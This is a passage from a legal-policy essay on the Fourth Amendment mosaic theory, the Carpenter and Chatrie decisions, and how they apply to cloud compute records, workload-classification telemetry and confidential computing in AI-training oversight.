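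Someone can accept that combined records reveal more and still want Congress to solve the problem, or want courts to protect every record of a certain type, however few the police collect. The government therefore did not contradict itself by relying on aggregation in *Sims* and opposing the mosaic theory in *Jones*. The only argument it could no longer consistently make was that a collection reveals no more than its parts.

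### Kerr's critique

Orin Kerr, then a law professor at George Washington University, named the privacy theory in a blog post on the day of the *Maynard* decision. His 2012 article remains the fullest case against it. He objects first that it abandons the *sequential approach*, in which courts examine each step of an investigation separately. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the two acts separately. Judges use the time and place of each act to decide whether the officer needed a warrant and what evidence to exclude if he broke the rules. If a month of separate acts can together count as one search, judges have to work out the rules on warrants and excluding evidence again.

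Courts would also need to choose a standard. Ginsburg compared the tracking with what a stranger could see, Alito with what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor with what the government should be able to find out. Kerr thinks people's expectations are an especially poor guide, because most people know little about surveillance and may get their ideas from television. If television led them to expect more advanced surveillance, everyone's constitutional rights could shrink.

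The theory also leaves unclear when a mosaic search takes place. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated only how the government acquires information, whereas European courts also examine how governments store and analyze it. Alito and Sotomayor wrote about cataloguing and aggregating movements, which happens after collection. If the analysis is the search, judges must decide whether merely storing records in one database is enough. They must also decide what to do when a private company collects the data and the government only analyzes it, since the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it.

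Kerr's most damaging objection is the *grouping problem* of deciding which acts to add together. A tracker might switch on for one hour a day over 28 days, and a court could count that as 28 days or 28 hours. Suppose the limit is seven days. Police might track a suspect for five days, give up, and track him for three more several years later. They might combine six days of GPS with three days of phone records and a day of following him on foot. State police might track him for five days, and federal agents, unaware of the first investigation, for another five. Judges could add up the days in any of these cases, but they can't determine from the Fourth Amendment's text or history whether they should.

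A court that found a mosaic search would then have to decide what makes it reasonable. A warrant must describe the place to search, but a mosaic search happens wherever the suspect goes. It is also unclear what probable cause would have to show. In 2011 a federal magistrate judge in Maryland refused to let agents track a fugitive's phone because his location, though useful for catching him, wasn't itself evidence of a crime. Courts might require a warrant for every mosaic search, require only some suspicion, or demand stronger evidence as the surveillance continues.

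The mosaic theory also complicates remedies. Courts often exclude evidence that police obtained unconstitutionally. If the limit is seven days and police track a car for ten, a judge could exclude all ten days or only the last three. Police might have seen the crime on day two, when the tracking was still lawful. An officer who couldn't tell where the limit was might also have acted in good faith, in which case the court would probably admit everything. And a defendant can challenge only a violation of his own rights. In a case Kerr cites, three heroin dealers shared three cars, and police tracked one car for two months and the others for a few days, so it is hard to say whose rights the combined tracking violated.

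Kerr accepts that computers have given the police new powers and that courts may need to restore the old balance, a process he calls *equilibrium-adjustment*. He wants courts to do this by treating a technique as a search whenever the police use it, however briefly, as the Supreme Court did with the bugged telephone booth in *Katz*. Where courts don't do that, he would leave the matter to legislators, who can set an arbitrary limit and change it as technology changes.

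He also fears that vague protection by courts would discourage legislation. Congress passed privacy laws for bank records after *Miller* and for dialed numbers after *Smith* because the Supreme Court had refused to protect either. His evidence that the mosaic theory would discourage such laws is weak, as he admits, and consists mainly of two location-privacy bills that stalled in the months after *Jones*.

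### One customer, three agencies

Grouping is particularly hard for oversight data, because agencies with different jobs would hold different pieces. Suppose a biologist rents chips to train a model that predicts how a protein misfolds. Three agencies send her cloud provider separate requests, each of them lawful on its own:

- In March, the Commerce Department asks who owns her company, because one investor lives abroad. The records show that she and her brother own most of it.
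- In June, the Internal Revenue Service obtains her payment records to check a tax credit. A charity for families with Huntington's disease pays part of the bill.
- In September, the FBI obtains a month of connection logs while investigating a hacker who used one of the same networks. They show that she logs in every Tuesday from a neurology clinic.

Each agency learns little beyond what it was looking for. But Huntington's is an inherited disease, and an official who read all three files might conclude that it runs in her family and that she is a patient. She may only work with the clinic, but a wrong guess could harm her too.

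Under the sequential approach there was no search, because each request was lawful. Ginsburg's test favors finding one, since no stranger would have seen all three sets of records. The result under Alito's test depends on whether people expect these agencies to pool their files, and opinions on that surely differ. Sotomayor's test comes closest to the idea of a surveillance capability. Under her test it matters whether officials could assemble the picture "more or less at will", so a shared database could be a problem before anyone looks up the biologist.

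A judge who wanted to help the biologist would still have to decide when the search happened. In March there was nothing to combine, and when the FBI acquired the last piece in September, its agents may not have known about the others. If the search happens when an agency merges the files, that agency may have collected none of them. The biologist may never learn of any of this, and if nobody prosecutes her, there is no trial at which to exclude the evidence.

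A statute could handle the case more simply, for example by forbidding the Commerce Department to share its file without a court order. That supports Kerr's preference for legislation, provided a legislature acts.

### Replies to Kerr

*In Defense of the Mosaic Theory* (Rosenzweig, 2017) answered Kerr while *Carpenter* was before the Supreme Court. Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, agrees that the theory has flaws but considers it better than the alternatives. Governments and advertisers already use large collections of data to learn things that no single record reveals, and he thinks the law should reflect this. He warns that justices who want to limit tracking but reject the mosaic theory may have to abandon the third-party doctrine for digital records. That would make it much harder for investigators to get the bank, telephone and travel records they rely on.

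Rosenzweig worries less than Kerr about drawing lines, since courts often draw somewhat arbitrary ones. He thinks one day of location data is too little to require a warrant, and that about three months is the most police should get without one, because analysts can reliably identify a home or office from two to three months of data. He would apply the rule to any surveillance method that police use for long enough. He finds it harder to decide which sources to group, but would count different sources together if officials intend to build a large collection. This would cover an agency that set out to merge the biologist's files, but not one that came across them separately.

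Rosenzweig thought Carpenter should lose even under the mosaic theory, but he misunderstood the facts. He believed the police had used tower dumps from near the robberies, when they had obtained 127 days of Carpenter's own records. That is over Rosenzweig's three-month limit, so his rule would have favored Carpenter.

The law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron would base the test on the technology rather than on the number of days it was used. According to Wilson's *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (2021), they would ask whether the technology makes broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible, given what it can do, how widely the government can use it and how much it costs. If so, any use of it would be a search. After *Carpenter*, Kerr also proposed a rule based on categories. It would protect even a single data point from records that could not have existed before the digital age,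 that people create without a meaningful choice, and that tend to reveal an intimate picture of someone's life.

Wilson reads *Carpenter* as a compromise between judging a search by the type of record and by the amount obtained. A court would first ask what a type of record could reveal in bulk, then whether the police obtained enough of it in the particular case.

Police can follow rules based on categories much more easily than a running count of days. But such rules would protect the biologist less, because records of ownership and payment existed long before computers and seem innocuous on their own. The harm to her comes from combining the records, and both Kerr's rule and Gray and Citron's would let courts ignore that.

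Ohm (2019), in *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter*, argues that the Supreme Court has already endorsed the mosaic theory "in effect" by considering the depth and breadth of the data. He expects the Court's reasoning to cover the web-browsing records that internet providers hold, and probably even massive collections of bank and telephone records, although the Court said it was not disturbing *Smith* and *Miller*.

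Ohm also emphasizes cost, citing an estimate by Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani that GPS tracking is 28 times cheaper than following a car covertly, and that tracking a phone costs just over half as much as GPS tracking. High costs used to protect people because the police could afford to follow only a few suspects. If the law protects only what people currently expect, its protection could disappear as they get used to cheap surveillance. Ohm would keep requiring warrants even then, which avoids Kerr's objection to basing rights on what the public happens to believe about the police.

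### How lower courts have used Carpenter

The best early count of how judges applied *Carpenter* is in law professor Matthew Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020). Tokson found more than 600 decisions that cited *Carpenter*, only seven of which used the phrase "mosaic theory" or something like it. In the roughly 550 decisions he analyzed, he found 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to a new question about searches. The amount of data mattered in 71 of them, and judges did not reject it as a consideration in any of the other 68. Including the opinions that discussed the theory by name, he counted about 73 in favor of it and 3 against.

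Tokson distinguishes a weak form of the theory from a strong one. Under the weak form, a judge considers how much information the police sought with one kind of surveillance. Under the strong form, the judge considers everything the government knows about a person, so a request for someone's utility bills might become a search because officials already know which doctor he sees and what he eats. The 73 opinions Tokson counted support the weak form. He says courts have not broadly adopted the strong form and agrees with Kerr that they should reject it. The biologist would need the strong form to win, so those opinions give her little support.

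Courts also disagree about whether the Supreme Court adopted the theory at all, as Fairbanks (2021) shows in *Masterpiece or Mess*. A Florida appeals court said that *Carpenter* did not address it. A federal judge in Alabama complained that it had puzzled judges and scholars and said he was deciding the case on other grounds, but then noted that police had tracked the truck in question for only 22 hours. The results vary widely:

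| Court | What police obtained | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, highest court (2020) | Past phone locations | Yes, if they cover more than six hours |
| New York, trial court (2019) | Two days of past phone locations | No |
| New York, another trial court (2018) | Three days of past phone locations | Yes |
| South Carolina, appeals court (2020) | Five days of past phone locations | Yes |
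| Texas, highest criminal court (2019) | Less than three hours of live phone tracking | No |
| Washington State, highest court (2019) | Live phone location | Yes, for any length of time |
| Colorado, appeals court (2019) | Three months of video from a camera on a pole | Yes |
| Federal appeals court in Boston (2020) | Eight months of video from a camera on a pole | No |

The Boston court later reheard its case with all its judges, who split three to three in 2022 on whether the filming was a search.

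The mosaic theory does not always favor privacy. Fairbanks points out that courts that reject it tend to protect phone location data from the first minute, while courts that accept it may let police collect a day or two of data without a warrant. With cameras, courts that reject the theory tend to protect less, because each moment judged separately shows only what any passerby could see. The theory also makes it hard for police to know the rules in advance. An officer who looks up a license plate can't know until after the search whether it will return two photographs of the car or two hundred.

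These courts came closest to judging combined sources in a case about Baltimore. In 2020 the city's police tested planes that photographed most of the city for up to 12 hours a day, and could consult the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot too small to identify. Community activists sued, but a panel of the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, upheld the program. The panel refused to consider that police could use street cameras and license plate readers to follow the dots from day to day. Chief Judge Roger Gregory dissented on that point.

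In 2021 the full court reversed the decision by eight votes to seven, and Gregory wrote the majority opinion. He took into account that police could identify the dots using other information they already had. The ruling is the most useful precedent for someone who objects to combining records. But it concerned one police department's program, which recorded nearly everyone outdoors, whereas the biologist's records came from three agencies that each asked a narrow question.

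Fairbanks (2023), in *Eyes in the Sky*, considers the mosaic theory a poor answer to mass surveillance, even after the Baltimore activists' victory. He argues that legislators are better able than courts to balance privacy against the needs of the police, and that court rulings may give legislators an excuse not to act.

Lower courts still disagreed in 2024. In July, a panel of the federal appeals court in Richmond held that obtaining two hours of a man's location records from Google was not a search, largely because two hours revealed little about his life. A month later, the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that obtaining one hour of Google location records was a search. The Supreme Court took up the Richmond case, *Chatrie*, and decided it in June 2026.

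## Chatrie v. United States and records held by cloud companies

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a cell phone, but police had no suspect. In June they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to disclose which phones were in a particular area at a particular time.

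The warrant went to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. More than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In this case the geofence was a circle with a radius of 150 meters, which also took in a church. Google released the data in three steps:

1. It gave police the positions of 19 unnamed users who were inside the circle during the hour around the robbery.
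2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. He pleaded guilty and appealed, arguing that police had searched his data under an invalid warrant. The trial judge had agreed but admitted the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. An appeals panel then found that no search had occurred, and the full appeals court split seven to seven on that point.

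On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason.

### Why two hours of data were enough

Kagan built on *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone company records, and found Google's data more intrusive in almost every way. Google could locate a phone to within 20 meters about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Police could also look back at any place that later interested them, such as a private home or the site of a protest march.

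Kagan added a reason that was not in *Carpenter*. Few people know that their phone company keeps location records, but Google's users edited theirs and consulted them, for instance to find a restaurant they had visited. She compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even though Google stores them.

The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan replied that a short trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer can reveal a great deal. She added, more fundamentally, that an officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The recordings in *Katz*, the telephone booth case, lasted only 18 minutes. The government also conceded that following someone's phone into a home would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that what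 officers find does not make a search lawful or unlawful.

The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location. She wrote that almost everything people do on a phone requires them to turn something on, so treating each such choice as consent would leave emails and photographs unprotected too.

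### The other opinions and what the Court left open

The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the warrant's second and third steps were unconstitutional, because the officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Data on three of the nine users they settled on showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

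Gorsuch would abandon the reasonable-expectation test. He asked why an hour of digital tracking invades privacy when an officer could lawfully follow the same man for an hour. In his view the location data was Chatrie's property, one of the "effects" the Fourth Amendment names, even though Google held it, just as a person who gives his car keys to a valet still owns the car. Chatrie could edit, export and delete the data, and Google had promised to keep others out.

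Justice Alito dissented, joined in part by Justices Thomas and Barrett. He called the ruling advisory because the good-faith exception would probably leave the conviction in place. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) makes the same prediction. Alito also pointed out that the technique was already obsolete. Since July 2025 Google has kept Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Google's decision to move the data has therefore protected its users more completely than the ruling did.

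On the merits, Alito thought Chatrie had knowingly given Google the information for Google's own business use, as a depositor does with a bank. He also asked how judges would now decide which records are protected. Bank records can show which doctors a person visits and which churches he donates to, yet *Miller* still leaves them unprotected. The majority did not explain how to treat search histories or payment apps, or what happens when one company combines a customer's data from several services, as the large cloud companies do. Alito expects this to make protected records harder to distinguish from unprotected ones.

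### What remains of the mosaic theory

The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may in practice end the mosaic theory. For phone location records, judges no longer need to decide how many hours or days make a search. Rulings that let police obtain a day or two of past locations without a warrant can't survive. Kagan's reasons for refusing a grace period also resemble Kerr's 2012 objections to the theory. She asked when the limit would reset if police got six hours of records without a warrant, and whether state and federal investigators would each get six.

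Quantity still matters earlier in the analysis, in deciding whether the third-party doctrine applies. Kagan relied on how much the whole database could reveal to explain why it did not. She called the database a "virtual panopticon" and thought it made little difference that police had looked at only two hours of data. Wilson had found two steps in *Carpenter*: what such records could reveal in bulk, and how much police obtained. Kagan kept the first step for location data and dropped the second.

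This brings the law closer to the idea of a surveillance capability, since a database's power now counts even if officials use only a small part of it. But her opinion concerned one kind of record from one company, and nothing in it turns separate lawful requests into a search when an agency later merges the results. The biologist whose cloud records went to three agencies would still struggle to challenge the combined file. She would have a stronger objection to one part of it, the connection logs that placed her at a neurology clinic every Tuesday.

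### How far the ruling extends

Lawyers disagree about how much *Chatrie* changed the law. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) calls it the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century and thinks it dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. In *Unpacking the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision*, Dreeben (2026) considers it narrow and incremental. Dreeben used to represent the government before the Court as deputy solicitor general.

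*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government. Kerr argued that people have rights in a "virtual private locker", or online storage that they control, but that Chatrie probably lacked enough control over his location records. He also thought that Chatrie had given up the protection of *Carpenter* by opting in, but the majority rejected that argument. The justices did agree with Kerr that they should not rely on the short duration. After the ruling, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

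Solove finds three factors in the opinion and thinks any one of them can make government data gathering a search:

- *What* the data is, such as sensitive information about someone's private life.
- *How* the government gathers it, whatever it turns up.
- *How much* it gathers, if the result is an exhaustive record of a life.

The factors are useful, but they may predict too much protection. Years of bank statements would seem to satisfy the first and third, yet the Court left *Miller* standing. Kagan's reasoning depended on whether the customer had really shared the data as well as on how sensitive it was. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) turns this into a two-part test. Under that test, the third-party doctrine does not apply if the data is highly sensitive and the customer did not hand it over for the company's own use.

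John Wrench of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argues that the Court now applies the *Katz* test in light of founding-era principles, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026). The two that Kagan invoked are protecting people against arbitrary power and putting obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance". On Wrench's reading, *Miller* and *Smith* extend to new kinds of records only where their reasoning fits those principles. But he adds that applying the principles still requires judges to weigh factors that nobody has ranked. Two judges who accept his reading could therefore disagree about the same cloud account.

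License plate cameras may be the next test, according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*. A challenge to the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, was already before the federal appeals court in Richmond when the justices ruled. Those cameras photograph cars on public roads, while a phone also goes indoors, and Kagan relied on that difference.

### Four compute records

No court has applied *Chatrie* to compute records, so the ratings below are inferences from the opinions. They assume an American customer and use Solove's factors.

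| Record | What | How | How much | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Name, address, payment method | Request for an ordinary business record | One entry | Weak |
| Monthly chip hours | A usage total | Request for a billing record | 12 numbers a year | Very weak |
| A year of timestamped usage logs | Working habits and login locations | Search of automatic records, after the fact | Up to 525,600 entries, at one a minute | Moderate, but strong for login locations |
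| Stored model files | The customer's own work | Entry into private storage | Potentially the whole account | Strong |

**Identity.** Customers share their names and payment details with the provider, in the ordinary sense of sharing, because it needs them. Before *Chatrie*, courts also refused to protect internet addresses. *7th Circ. Allows Feds To Obtain IP Address Via Third Party* (Daniels, 2016) reports such a ruling from the federal appeals court in Chicago. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Valladares and Rajan (2026), two public defenders in Nevada, ask the Supreme Court to reconsider whether people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in internet addresses and basic account information.

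The claim is stronger if officials start from what someone did and then ask for the name. Police learned Chatrie's name only in the third step, after studying his movements. An agency might similarly ask a provider to identify everyone whose usage looked like AI training during a certain week. Laperruque and Ringrose call this a *reverse search* and note that the Court set no rules for it. At oral argument, Justice Kavanaugh suggested requiring probable cause that everyone in a geofence was either a suspect or a witness. Most customers in a sweep for AI training would be neither, since training a model is not a crime.

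**Monthly chip hours.** A monthly total shows only how much a customer bought, and the provider needs it for billing. A customer could cite Kagan's statement that protection does not depend on the quantity of information, but that rule applies only to types of records the Fourth Amendment already protects. *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) supports distinguishing totals from detailed logs. The appeals court in Chicago held that a city utility searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings showed what was happening inside. The court contrasted these readings with the single monthly figure from an older meter.

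**Usage logs** are the hardest records to classify. Computers create them automatically, they can cover people nobody suspected at the time, and a year of them may show when someone works, travels and falls ill. Entries that reveal where someone logged in are close to the location data in *Chatrie*, although an internet address often identifies only a city or an institution. Entries on processor activity are less similar. Few people need to rent AI chips to take part in society, whereas Kagan stressed that phones are part of everyday life. A government lawyer could also cite *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). According to William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in that case that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, but a search history is usually more personal than a log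 of processor activity.

**Model files.** A customer stores model weights, code and training data for her own purposes, much as she would store the emails and documents on Kagan's list. Kerr's locker theory would protect them too, and Gorsuch would probably call them her effects. Alito's argument about Google's files is weaker here because the customer made the model herself, whereas Google compiled Chatrie's location record. She would have no such claim over a copy she published for anyone to download. The provider's terms may also allow it to inspect files, which leads to separate disputes about searches by private companies.

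A strong Fourth Amendment claim does not always mean that an agency needs a warrant. Kagan wrote that officials generally need one when they search for evidence of a crime. In the Naperville case, the court found the meter readings reasonable without a warrant, largely because the city was running a utility, not investigating crimes. An AI regulator would make the same argument about usage logs, and the argument might well succeed if the regulator could not pass the logs to the police. Under *Patel*, the hotel-register case, an inspection that is not a criminal investigation may require only that the business have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

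### Companies, universities and individuals

The type of customer matters most for the logs. An individual has the strongest claim, because her account history also shows what she did each day. A large company has Fourth Amendment rights in its offices and papers, but its combined usage shows the activity of a business. Kagan wrote about what an *individual* expects and about the "privacies of life", and a court could easily find that processor records from a company with 5,000 employees reveal none of these privacies.

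A company's model weights may be its most valuable secret. Under Gorsuch's approach, protection would depend more on who owns the files than on how intimate they are, so companies would gain more from his reasoning than from Kagan's. Under *Morton Salt*, regulators could still demand information relevant to enforcing a valid law.

A university usually holds its labs' cloud accounts and can agree to disclose the records, so an agency may not need to approach the cloud provider at all. A student in a lab might still have grounds to object. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), the Supreme Court let a union official challenge the seizure of papers from an office he shared with colleagues, even though the papers belonged to the union. By analogy, she might be able to challenge the disclosure of a private folder or her own login locations, but probably not of the lab's total usage. Her claim would be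 weaker if the university had told her that it monitored the account.

A company's records can also be personal. The biologist's company belongs to her and her brother, and its logs may reveal as much about her as a personal account would. A rule that gave companies less protection would work badly unless it also depended on how many people a record describes.

### When the government buys the records

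*Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded. The justices did not say whether an agency may buy the same data from a willing seller, and Solove answers "Maybe." Laperruque and Ringrose think the majority's reasoning points toward protecting purchased data too. They argue that if using an app does not give the government free access to someone's location data, paying for the data should not change that. But they expect officials to keep looking for ways around the ruling. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to location data it buys if the data carries an advertising ID instead of a phone number. Others can often connect that ID to a person.

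Federal law partly closes this route for cloud records. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that sell storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to a government agency without legal process. But it does not stop them from selling non-content records to a private business, so an agency might be able to buy usage logs from that business without legal process.

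A company may also hand over records voluntarily, as Nvidia could do with the customer lists it collects. The Fourth Amendment would then apply only if the company was acting as the government's agent. A customer could argue that a company dependent on export licenses did not really act voluntarily. To win, she would need evidence that officials had requested the list or pressed for it, and such arrangements are usually secret.

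Laperruque and Ringrose would rather have Congress act than wait years for a suitable case. They favor the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The House version applied to records that an agency obtains "in exchange for anything of value", so it might not cover a customer list that a company gives away.

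## Looking inside encrypted workloads

A customer has a strong constitutional claim to keep officials out of her stored model files, but a regulator looking for a dangerous model would want to see them. Congress could instead require compute providers to find out what their biggest customers are training. The 2024 Commerce proposal came close to this. It would have required providers to report models that could help hackers. A provider can estimate the size of a job and usually recognize it as training without opening a file. But it would have to look inside to learn what the model is for, and customers can now prevent that by encrypting their work.

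### What a provider can measure from outside

Cloud providers already hold most of the records they would need to judge the size and type of a customer's job, as Heim, Fist and colleagues found in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They keep billing records, and they measure power use and the traffic between computers to keep their equipment running properly. Some also measure how busy each processor and its memory are. Providers don't normally keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

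Estimating size takes only multiplication. Suppose a customer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip performs an effective $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. The total is

$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.776 \times 10^6) \approx 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

That is three times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ but less than a third of California's $10^{26}$. At the same rate, the customer would need about 32,000 chips to reach $10^{26}$ in 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 H100s running at 34% of their peak, although a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second would imply about 38,000. This difference could decide whether a customer has to report, so a law should state which speeds providers must assume.

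The total also sets only an upper limit on the size of any single job. The customer might have trained one large model or a dozen small ones, or trained nothing and spent the 90 days answering users' questions with a finished model. Telling these apart is called *workload classification*. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while the load on a finished model rises and falls with user demand.

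Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In tests on 162 workloads and nine kinds of chip, from a laptop card to the B200, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Training stands out partly because the computer has to make a prediction and then work backward to adjust the weights, which takes about three times as much computation for each piece of text as running the finished model. Accuracy was much lower, sometimes below 50%, when the researchers disguised training in ways new to the classifier.

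Even a small error rate matters when most customers are innocent. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the workloads that were not training. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 customers who say they only run finished models, and 100 of them are secretly training. If the published rates also applied to customers, the provider would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four flagged customers would be innocent. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare their work and investigating the doubtful cases. Disclosing her files may be the quickest way for an innocent customer to end such an investigation.

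### Sensors on the power cable

Software under the operator's control collects those chip readings, so a regulator that distrusts the operator may want its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. But they tested only one chip, and the method would need physical access and probably a regulator's continuous presence on site.

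Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to check an operator's declaration. An inspector records the current during the declared work, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current departs from those recordings. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, half of them within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This was also a test of one chip, with a very small model. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour unless inspectors found a way to combine the signals.

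Kimpson's method also requires more disclosure from the customer, who has to declare everything she does on the chip, because any unfamiliar work can set off the monitor's alarm, whether or not it is training. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A researcher trying out a new technique could set it off too.

None of these measurements can show what a model is for. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins might draw power similarly. Heim and colleagues add that providers currently can't verify which data a customer used, or whether she ran a particular safety test, without seeing her code or data.

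Yet very detailed measurements can reveal content. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving, which seems fair for nine numbers a second. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million samples a second, and cite other researchers who used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. The level of detail also mattered in *Naperville*, the smart-meter case. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one sample in 256 barely affected their accuracy, so a law could cap the sampling rate without weakening enforcement much.

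### What confidential computing hides

The large cloud companies encrypt stored data and data moving across networks, and they let customers keep the keys. But a processor ordinarily works on readable data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a sufficiently privileged operator can normally read a model's weights and its users' prompts in the computer's memory. *Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep the data unreadable to the provider while the chip works on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how Nvidia's version works:

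1. The chip carries a built-in key that proves its identity, and it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. The customer's virtual machine, an isolated part of the provider's computer, agrees on a secret key with the chip.
3. The customer checks the chip's proof of identity, a step called *attestation*, before running anything on it.
4. The virtual machine and the chip encrypt everything they send each other, and the hardware stops the provider's own software from reading their memory.
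5. When she shuts the machine down, the hardware destroys the keys.

Confidential computing also removes some measurements that a monitoring scheme might use. Nvidia switches off the chip's detailed performance counters, because they could reveal what the customer is doing, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and it can measure electricity and network traffic from outside. Confidential computing therefore hides a job's content much better than its size.

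A confidential machine can hold at most eight GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes groups of one, two, four or eight on Nvidia's B300 systems. The 10,000-chip run above would need 1,250 of the largest machines, and the customer would also have to encrypt the traffic between them. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that with better software and settings, a finished model can run confidentially at close to normal speed, though this is harder to achieve when training a model across many machines.

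The customer must also trust Nvidia instead of the provider. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) call Nvidia's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same hardware could one day help a regulator by checking particular facts about a job without exposing the customer's code or data. When Heim and colleagues reviewed such techniques in 2024, nobody had fully proved them in commercial use. Without them, a provider that had to determine a model's purpose would need to get past the encryption or persuade the customer to remove it.

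### When a provider becomes a government agent

Lu, who wrote *Compute Monitoring* as a Stanford law student, examines whether the government could make a provider do this. She starts from the principle that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a company searches a customer's files for its own reasons, officials may generally repeat the search without a warrant under the *private search doctrine*. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, it becomes a *government agent*, and the Fourth Amendment applies to its search.

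The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company that conducts a search is acting as the government's agent, so the federal appeals courts use their own. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own purposes. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits also treat a company as an agent if the government compelled it to search.

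Most of the recent cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report any such images they discover, but does not require them to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank-records case of the same name, Google had compared customers' files with the digital fingerprints of known images. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because no statute compelled it to compare them. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for its monitoring.

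A law that ordered providers to inspect training runs would differ on that point because the government would be compelling the search, which would be decisive under the Sixth and Eighth Circuits' test. In other circuits, the provider's motive would count. Lu finds no public sign that Amazon, Microsoft or Google look at the details of the models their customers train, so they could hardly claim that they would have looked anyway. The government could point to their usage policies, which forbid illegal and harmful uses, but a policy is weak evidence if the company has never enforced it by reading anyone's training data.

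Lu thinks the 2024 Commerce proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report only what they knew. Her reading is a little generous, because Commerce's broad definition of knowledge might have led a provider afraid of penalties to start looking. A court that took the company's word for its motives, as the court did in *Bebris*, would miss that pressure.

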